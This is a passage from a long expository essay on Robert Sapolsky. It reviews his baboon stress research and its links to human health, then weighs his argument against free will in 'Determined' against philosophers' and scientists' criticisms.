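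Sapolsky and Share considered four explanations for how the pattern passed to new males. Residents might have taught them by rewarding friendly behaviour or punishing aggression. The newcomers might have copied the resident males. They might have calmed down because the females were relaxed and friendly. Or calmer males might have chosen to join this troop. Inheritance was implausible because the newcomers came from many surrounding troops.

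To test these, they compared five young males who joined Forest Troop with twelve who joined the comparison groups.

- **Teaching.** If residents taught newcomers, their treatment of a newcomer should have depended on what he had just done. Sapolsky and Share checked the 20 minutes after his aggressive or friendly acts and found no such pattern.
- **Self-selection.** Calmer males should have behaved differently from the start. Forest Troop's newcomers attacked females and displaced them from feeding places as often as newcomers elsewhere.
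- **Copying.** Resident males treated newcomers much the same in all the troops, so a newcomer could have learned the local style only by watching how residents treated each other and the females. The data could not rule this out.
- **Relaxed females.** Females in Forest Troop groomed newcomers sooner and more often, and sat closer to them. This fits the default explanation.

Under the default explanation, any troop with two females per male might become calm. Sapolsky and Share looked at five published studies of troops with at least that ratio, and on every measure those troops resembled the comparison groups more than they resembled Forest Troop. They concluded that the shortage of aggressive males mattered more than the shortage of males overall. Marmot and Sapolsky later wrote that newcomers took on the troop's social style within about six months.

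The evidence for a lasting difference is good, because the whole male population had turned over, but the evidence for how it lasted is much weaker. The study did not find teaching or self-selection, but with five newcomers it could have detected only a large effect. Some of the statistical tests also counted each male in each year as a separate data point, which made the sample of ten males seem larger than it was. The main limitation is that the study covers only one troop after one accident. Sapolsky and Share called the evidence on transmission "obviously not conclusive" and thought the pattern might collapse if many males arrived at once or one of them exploited it.

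### Rank in other primates

If the treatment of low-ranking animals matters more than rank itself, species with different societies should show different hormone patterns. A 2003 paper that Sapolsky co-wrote tested this by comparing seven primate species. *The Monkey Puzzle* (Petticrew and Davey Smith, 2012) reproduces its figures. Low-ranking male olive baboons had 147 per cent of the basal cortisol of dominant males. The equivalent figure was 99 per cent for male rhesus monkeys and 45 per cent for female marmosets.

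According to Brunner, two conditions predicted the ratio. Low-ranking animals had relatively more cortisol where they faced more stressors and where they had fewer chances of support from kin and companions. Both conditions fit Sapolsky's account, but seven species is a small sample for separating the effects of two predictors.

The link between rank and cortisol also varies between groups of the same species. *Social correlates of the dominance rank and long-term cortisol levels* compares adult and adolescent male rhesus monkeys. Among the adults, who had the stricter hierarchy, low-ranking males received more severe aggression and had more cortisol. Among the adolescents, rank and cortisol were unrelated. The 99 per cent figure for rhesus monkeys therefore cannot represent every group, and the olive baboon figure may be no more general. Similarly, Fischer, Higham and colleagues (2019) argue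 in *Insights into the evolution of social systems and species from baboon studies* that the societies of the six baboon species differ too much for any one species to represent baboons as a whole.

### The Amboseli baboons

The largest test of Sapolsky's findings comes from Amboseli, also in Kenya, where researchers have followed mostly yellow baboons since 1971. Gesquiere and colleagues measured hormones in the droppings of 125 adult males from five groups over nine years. Princeton University's *High social rank comes at a price, researchers find* (2011) describes the data set as five to ten times greater than any earlier one of its kind in duration, number of groups and number of males.

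Their results confirmed that glucocorticoids generally rose as rank fell. The exception was the alpha, the top-ranking male, whose levels were higher than those of males ranked second to eighth and similar to those of males ranked ninth to fourteenth. Sapolsky had usually divided males into broad groups, such as an upper and a lower half, which would hide the alpha's higher levels. Males of all ranks had more glucocorticoids in unstable months, but the pattern across ranks stayed the same and high-ranking males kept their advantage.

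Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Sapolsky judged stability over a season, by how often lower-ranking males beat higher-ranking ones. Gesquiere and colleagues called a month stable if the same males held the top three places in the months before and after. Sapolsky also left out males who had recently fought or were guarding a mate. Alphas at Amboseli spent 29 per cent more time with fertile females than second-ranking males did, and were in 17 per cent more aggressive encounters. Excluding these males was sensible for measuring a basal level, but it would have left out many of the days when being alpha is most demanding.

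Duke University's *Being a Ladies' Man Comes at a Price for Alpha Male Baboons* (2025) reports on a later study of 204 Amboseli males over 14 years. Alphas had 6 per cent more glucocorticoids than other males, and less of a thyroid hormone that falls when an animal burns more energy than it eats. Both hormone levels were correlated with the time a male spent guarding females, but not with how often he threatened or fought other males. A male guarding a female has to leave his food whenever she walks off. So the alphas' high glucocorticoids seem to come largely from missed meals, a physical cause, whereas Sapolsky's explanation for low-ranking males is mostly psychological.

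In a review published in March 2021, Sapolsky found minimal direct evidence that glucocorticoids shorten wild primates' lives. A month later, in *Glucocorticoid exposure predicts survival in female baboons*, Campos, Archie and colleagues (2021) reported 14,173 measurements from 242 females in Amboseli. They estimated that a female whose level stayed near the top for her age throughout adulthood would live 5.4 years less, about a quarter of an adult female's life expectancy, than one whose level stayed near the bottom. They found no sign that a surge of the hormone shortly before death explained the difference.

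This strongly supports a link between glucocorticoids and survival, though an unmeasured hardship could have caused both the high hormone levels and the early deaths. It supports the claim about rank much less. The link remained when Campos and colleagues held social status constant, and earlier work at Amboseli had found no evidence that a female's own rank predicts her survival. Her mother's rank may matter, since *Early-life paternal relationships predict adult female survival in wild baboons* counts a low-ranking mother among six early hardships that together predict when a female will die.

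Glucocorticoids are also only one measure of stress. MacLeod, English and colleagues warn in *Stress in the social context* (2023) that researchers may rely on them too heavily because they are easy to measure. Sapolsky's darting was more intrusive than collecting droppings, but it also let him measure blood pressure, cholesterol and white cell counts.

### British civil servants

The baboon findings became well known in public health largely through a comparison with people. The epidemiologist Michael Marmot had studied 17,530 male civil servants in London, all with secure jobs and free health care. Men in the clerical grades were 2.2 times as likely to die of coronary heart disease as senior administrators, and the risk rose with each step down in grade. Smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol together explained only about a third of the difference. Marmot's group suspected that much of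 the rest came from psychological causes, such as having little control over one's work.

Studying baboons was a way to check whether this was plausible. Brunner, who worked on the follow-up study of civil servants, points out that total cholesterol differed little by rank in either species, while HDL cholesterol was lower in low-ranking baboons and in men in low civil service grades. Smoking and alcohol both affect HDL in people, but baboons neither smoke nor drink, so low rank can go with low HDL and high cortisol without these habits. The comparison doesn't establish how much of the difference among civil servants has the same cause.

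Petticrew and Davey Smith doubt that researchers should draw even general lessons for human health. They found 14 studies of social status or social stress and coronary artery disease in monkeys, all in captivity and most on a diet designed to clog the arteries. Low-ranking females tended to have more diseased arteries, but in some studies of males the dominant animals had more disease. They also criticise writers who cite a study of arteries in female monkeys alongside Sapolsky's work on cholesterol in male baboons, as if the two showed the same thing. Their review left out his baboons because he had not measured heart disease directly. The review is therefore evidence against a general link between low rank and heart disease, but it does not address his hormone findings.

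Sapolsky has made some of the same objections. Petticrew and Davey Smith quote him as calling it "virtually meaningless" to consider the bodily effects of rank without the other conditions that modify them. He and Marmot argue that the effects of rank depend on what it means in a particular society, including how much control it brings. People also belong to several hierarchies at once. For example, a junior clerk may be captain of a sports team.

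The comparison is weakest on lifespan. Among the civil servants, the men at the top lived longest, but Duke University reports that top-ranking male baboons at Amboseli age faster, judging by chemical changes to their DNA, and die younger than lower-ranking males.

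## The books and the argument against free will, from 1994

Sapolsky began writing for general readers while the laboratory and the baboon project were still running. *Why Zebras Don't Get Ulcers* came out in 1994 and reached its third edition in 2004. A zebra's stress response ends soon after a lion stops chasing it, but people can keep theirs going for months by worrying about their jobs. Sapolsky argues that this prolonged stress response makes them ill.

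The bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes most stomach ulcers, which weakens the link to stress implied by the title *Why Zebras Don't Get Ulcers*. Sapolsky accepts this in the third edition but points out that most infected people never get an ulcer. He argues that stress affects which of them do, partly by slowing the repair of the stomach wall.

*A Primate's Memoir* (2001) alternates between the lives of his baboons and his own education in East African life and politics. Sapolsky treats the baboons as individuals with their own temperaments, which fits his finding that males of the same rank can differ widely in their hormones. In 2008 he won the Lewis Thomas Prize for science writing and the Carl Sagan Prize for popularising science. His Stanford lectures on human behavioural biology went online in 2011 and brought him a much larger audience.

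### One act and its causes

*Behave* (2017) reportedly grew out of those lectures. In the book, Sapolsky takes something a person has just done and looks for its causes, starting with the second before and working back to the evolution of the species. He used pulling a trigger as an example in a TED talk that year. According to Lizhi FM's transcript, he called the muscle movements "totally boring" because the same movement is appalling in one setting and heroic in another.

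Suppose a police officer shoots a man who turns out to have been holding a phone. In the last second, the officer's amygdala reacted to a threat and his frontal cortex, which restrains impulses, failed to stop him. In the minute before, he had seen a dark object in a badly lit street, and an unconscious bias may have drawn his eye to this man. Hormones had been acting on him for hours. Androgens such as testosterone can make a neutral face look hostile, and glucocorticoids change how people weigh risks.

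Over the previous years, experience had strengthened some connections in the officer's brain and weakened others. His frontal cortex was still developing when he was a teenager, and his childhood and his time in the womb had shaped it before that. His genes affected how he responded to all of this. He learned from his culture which insults and threats call for force, and Sapolsky traces such habits back to whether a people's ancestors farmed or herded. Herds are easy to steal, so herders gain more from a reputation for hitting back. Evolution also gave the officer a brain that can register a threat before he has thought about it.

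Some of the research behind this kind of account is disputed. *Behave* draws on a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings, which found that judges granted about 65 per cent of requests just after a meal break and almost none just before the next one. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon objected that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last before a break, so hunger may explain much less of the pattern than it seemed to.

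Sapolsky also still uses a 2003 finding that one variant of a serotonin gene raises the risk of depression only in people who suffered serious trauma in childhood. In *In defense of our lives as biological machines* (2025) he acknowledges the long controversy over whether the finding replicates, and calls his belief that it is generally sound a "personal bias". A post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science suggests that he relies on studies of social priming, in which small cues supposedly change behaviour. Such studies have often failed to replicate. The post is weak evidence about his books, because the blogger had not read the book in question and was going by a 2010 newspaper article.

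Sapolsky's general account does not depend on any one of these studies. Even if hunger barely affects judges, other things still do. But when studies like these don't hold up, it is harder to say how strongly each cause acts, which matters because Sapolsky claims that the causes together fully explain behavior.

### From the courtroom to *Determined*

Sapolsky first applied this reasoning to the law in a 2004 paper, *The frontal cortex and the criminal justice system*. American courts had been narrowing the insanity defence to the single question of whether mental illness kept the defendant from understanding the act or knowing it was wrong. Sapolsky objected that people with a damaged frontal cortex may know an act is wrong and still be unable to stop themselves.

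At this stage his argument mainly concerned people with an impairment. But the paper also described how the frontal cortex matures late, weakens under stress and alcohol, and varies among healthy people. If severe damage excuses a defendant completely, it is hard to see why a frontal cortex that works somewhat worse than average should not excuse one partly. Sapolsky eventually concluded that no line can be drawn between people who are responsible for their actions and people who are not.

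He also made the argument in court, testifying about the brains of defendants who faced the death penalty. He wanted juries to see the crime as a measure of damage to the defendant's nervous system, not of the defendant's moral worth. In an interview quoted by Mind Matters (2024), he calls the effort "almost entirely futile", since his side lost 11 of 13 cases.

By the time of a later law lecture, Sapolsky had extended his position to everyone, telling his audience that there is "no free will whatsoever". He opened the lecture with the case of a French court that tried a pig and her piglets in 1457 for killing a boy. In *Nohwere* (2022), Alces and Sapolsky challenged the idea of intent, on which much of contract, tort and criminal law depends, and traced intentions to biological causes that nobody chooses.

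### The argument

*Determined* (2023) is the full statement of his case. Sapolsky does not set it out formally, but it amounts to this:

1. The state of a person's brain and body, together with the surroundings, produces whatever the person does next.
2. Earlier biology and earlier surroundings wholly produced that state, and the person controlled neither.
3. A person acts freely, in the sense that would justify blame or praise, only if the brain produces the act independently of that history.
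4. Therefore nobody acts freely, and nobody deserves blame or praise.

In *You did it of your own free will?* (2024), an extract from the book, Sapolsky illustrates the argument with a man collecting garbage at a graduation ceremony. He says that this man and one of the graduates would change places if each had had the other's genes, prenatal environment and childhood, and that this is what he means by determinism. He says he will be satisfied if readers conclude only that they have much less free will than they thought. The research in *Behave* supports this weaker claim fairly well. The full argument needs more support, because it requires a person's history to determine every choice, not just influence it.

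Sapolsky considers three ways free will might survive. One is chaos, the tendency of some systems, such as the weather, to magnify tiny differences until nobody can predict the outcome. He replies that an unpredictable event can still follow strictly from earlier ones. This is correct, but he blurs the point in his 2025 paper, where he writes that any moment contains several possible futures because complicated things are chaotic. Chaos alone would only keep people from knowing which single future was coming.

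Some defenders of free will appeal to emergence, in which a whole has properties that its parts lack. An ant colony can find a short route to food even though no ant has a map. Sapolsky accepts that minds emerge from neurons in this way, but he denies that the whole can change how its parts work. A neuron in the brain of someone agonising over a decision follows the same chemistry as any other neuron.

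The last is quantum chance. Sapolsky accepts that some events at the smallest scale have no determining cause, but argues that in a warm, wet brain they are so many and so small that they cancel out. Even if one did affect behaviour, the result would be random, and people control random behaviour no more than behaviour fixed in advance. The second reply is stronger because it does not depend on how the brain handles noise. It also explains why he calls himself a "hard incompatibilist", meaning someone who thinks that people lack free will whether or not determinism is true.

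### What freedom requires

Compatibilists hold that people can act freely and be responsible even if determinism is true. They can accept everything Sapolsky says about where choices come from and reject only his claim that a free act must be independent of the person's history. John Martin Fischer, a compatibilist philosopher who reviewed *Determined*, complains that Sapolsky builds this requirement into the meaning of "free will" and never argues for it. The neuroscientist Uri Maoz, who reviewed the book in *Science*, also found it dismissive of compatibilism, though well written and worth reading.

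For Fischer, responsibility depends on whether people can recognise reasons and act on them. Suppose one driver has a seizure at the wheel and another speeds because he is late. Both events have causes that go back before the drivers were born. But the late driver would have slowed down if he had seen a police car, and nothing the other driver saw could have made him brake. This difference remains even if determinism is true. Fischer therefore thinks that exchanging the graduate and the garbage collector shows only what determinism implies, not whether either of them acts freely in the life he actually has.

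Mark Balaguer (2025), in *Sapolsky-Freedom and Libertarian-Freedom*, adds that Sapolsky has picked a kind of freedom that nobody wants, because people would gain nothing from choices uninfluenced by their own preferences or by what they had learned from their parents. Balaguer also argues that this is not what "free will" ordinarily means, since a man can say without contradiction that his mother influenced his decision and that he made it of his own free will.

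An experiment by Andrew Vonasch, Scott Danielson and Alfred Mele supports Balaguer on what people ordinarily mean by free will. They described several decisions to volunteers and varied how strongly genes, neurons, culture and existing tastes influenced each one. Between 79 and 92 per cent of the volunteers still saw free will, but most saw none when a brain implant and a drug controlled the person. Sapolsky answers that intuitions are a poor guide, and that people in the seventeenth century had very different ones about slavery. This is a good reason not to let a survey decide who deserves punishment, but it does less to defend his own definition, because a survey can find out what people mean by a phrase.

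His better answer is in the 2025 paper, part of a symposium on *Determined* in the philosophy journal *Teorema*. He grants that a customer who asks for chocolate ice cream knows what she is doing, is under no pressure and could have asked for vanilla. But he argues that she did not choose to become someone who wants chocolate. Sapolsky thinks that in judging a life, the source of a person's intentions matters far more than her freedom to carry them out.

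This supplies some of the argument that Fischer found missing. It also shows that the real disagreement is over what follows from the fact that nobody can create their own character from nothing. Sapolsky concludes that nobody is responsible, whereas compatibilists conclude that responsibility cannot require people to have created their own character.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett was the best-known defender of compatibilism. He debated Sapolsky on 11 December 2023 at an event listed by How To Academy, *Do We Have Free Will?* (2023). Dennett had long argued that luck averages out over a lifetime, so that most adults end up competent enough to be held responsible. Sapolsky objects in *Determined* that luck tends to accumulate. A child born into poverty is more likely to meet violence, bad schools and illness later. The evidence favours Sapolsky on this point, but a compatibilist can accept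 that luck is unequal and still hold that most people have enough self-control to be responsible for what they do.

### Whether the past settles each choice

Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist and neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, disputes an earlier step in the argument, the claim that a person's history wholly produces each act. In *Undetermined* (2025), Mitchell agrees that genes, development and experience all influence behaviour. He argues that Sapolsky's evidence is statistical and concerns one influence at a time, and that it does not show that the influences together leave only one possible outcome. Neurons are noisy, and Sapolsky himself accepts that physics is not deterministic at its most fundamental level.

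Mitchell also describes what he thinks is left for a person to do, comparing the brain to a legal system. A country with a constitution, laws and precedents still needs judges, because no set of rules could state in advance how to weigh every consideration in every case. Similarly, a brain cannot hold ready-made weights for every situation, because the possible combinations are practically infinite. People have to work out what matters as they go, and in his view the person is deciding when they do this.

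Sapolsky replies that animals deal with endless situations by sorting them into categories. Even a sea slug does this, without needing a separate instruction for each event. A person's history determines which categories he forms and what he puts in them, as when a biased police officer scans a crowd and settles on members of one group. This answers the objection that a determined brain would need an impossible amount of programming, but not the objection about noise, and it adds no evidence that a person's history leaves only one outcome.

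They also disagree about self-control. Mitchell says that people deliberately shape their own characters over time, so part of what they become is up to them. Sapolsky responds with a 1974 experiment by the psychologist George Ainslie, in which pigeons could peck a lever for a little food at once or wait and get more. About 95 per cent pecked. Ainslie then added a second lever that disabled the first, and about 30 per cent of the pigeons learned to use it, which forced them to wait. Sapolsky concludes that an animal can manage its own weaknesses without free will, and that the task is to explain how some brains became able to do so. Mitchell could fairly reply that these pigeons show a simple form of the capacity he has in mind. The two men had already debated online in October 2024, at an event advertised by the UC Davis Center for Mind and Brain.

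In these exchanges Sapolsky insists that humans are machines, of the same sort as sea slugs and chimpanzees but not microwave ovens. This may explain an earlier joke. When the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think, his whole answer in *What do I think about machines that think?* was that "it depends on who that person is". He did not explain the joke, but one interpretation is that people are the thinking machines, so the question is about what he thinks of people.

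Balaguer looks for freedom in a narrower set of decisions, those in which a person faces two options that seem equally good and simply picks one. If nothing in the prior state of the world favours either option, so that each has a probability of one half, the conscious decision itself settles what happens. Balaguer says that this is all the freedom from determinism anyone should want. He claims only that Sapolsky has given no good reason to rule such decisions out, not that they occur. He also points out that quantum events do not always cancel out, because laboratory measurements turn them into visible results.

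Sapolsky thinks no decision is ever evenly balanced, because hidden biological causes always tip it. He cites the many times science has found such causes where people had seen none, and asks his opponents to show where free will would fit. That record makes his view reasonable, but it is still a guess about the cases nobody has yet explained. Balaguer's view has a different problem. If a decision could equally have gone the other way with everything about the person unchanged, it looks much like a coin toss, and it is unclear why anyone should get more blame or praise for it.

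### A scientific or a philosophical question

In February 2025 the historian of science Jessica Riskin reviewed *Determined* in the *New York Review of Books*. She argued that science cannot prove there is no free will, because the question is philosophical. She also traced Sapolsky's outlook to theology. The philosopher Kieran Setiya (2025) recounts in the newsletter post *Reader's Digest* that she gave her readers a quiz on telling passages by Sapolsky from passages by John Calvin, the Protestant reformer.

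In *Determinism is not Fatalism*, Eclectic Inquiries lists two more of her charges, that the evidence for determinism is weak and that determinists reduce people to passive objects. The second is unfair to Sapolsky, who says plainly that people change. He thinks circumstances change them, in ways that depend on who they already were. For example, three people can watch the same film about the Rwandan genocide, and one leaves moved by the story, another impressed by the camerawork and the third annoyed by the noise in the cinema.

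A more serious charge is that he treats a philosophical question as a scientific one. Science can investigate how far genes and hormones account for behaviour, but no experiment could show that a free act must be independent of a person's history, or that blame is fair only if the act is free. His conclusion does not follow without those claims. *Free Agents vs. Determined Neuroscience and the Law of Personal Responsibility* (2025) similarly warns about moving answers between neuroscience, metaphysics and law, which use the same words in different senses.

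In an exchange of letters with Riskin, *Half-Cups Runneth Over*, Sapolsky restated his thesis that contemporary science shows free will to be a myth, and called his belief that the world would be more humane without it a "passing opinion". That description is modest, since he spends much of the second half of *Determined* on how to live without blame.

### Blame and punishment

Sapolsky would still protect the public from dangerous people. In a passage of *Behave* quoted by Quillette (2017), he compares them to cars with faulty brakes, which should be kept off the road but not hated. He would repair the person if possible and otherwise keep him away from others, without adding suffering on the grounds that he deserves it. Present courts are built around guilt and desert, so he told an interviewer quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Robert Sapolsky on (the lack of) free will and its consequences*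 (2020) that the whole criminal justice system "makes no sense".

Sapolsky thinks societies can make this change because they have made smaller ones before. People once blamed schizophrenia on bad mothers and dyslexia on laziness, and stopped when they learned the biological causes. Fischer agrees that those changes were good but calls the general lesson hasty. In his view, people with epilepsy are excused because seizures bypass their ability to act for reasons, not merely because seizures have causes. If so, finding the causes of ordinary behaviour would not excuse it.

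Fischer also objects that if detention serves only to protect others, the state must release a murderer as soon as he is harmless. Sapolsky admires Norway's treatment of Anders Breivik, who shot dead 69 people, most of them teenagers, at a summer camp and received 21 years in humane conditions. Fischer asks why Sapolsky would favour even 21 years if Breivik stopped being dangerous sooner. The Norwegian sentence combines desert with public protection, since the court fixed a term in proportion to the crime but judges can extend it for as long as Breivik remains dangerous.
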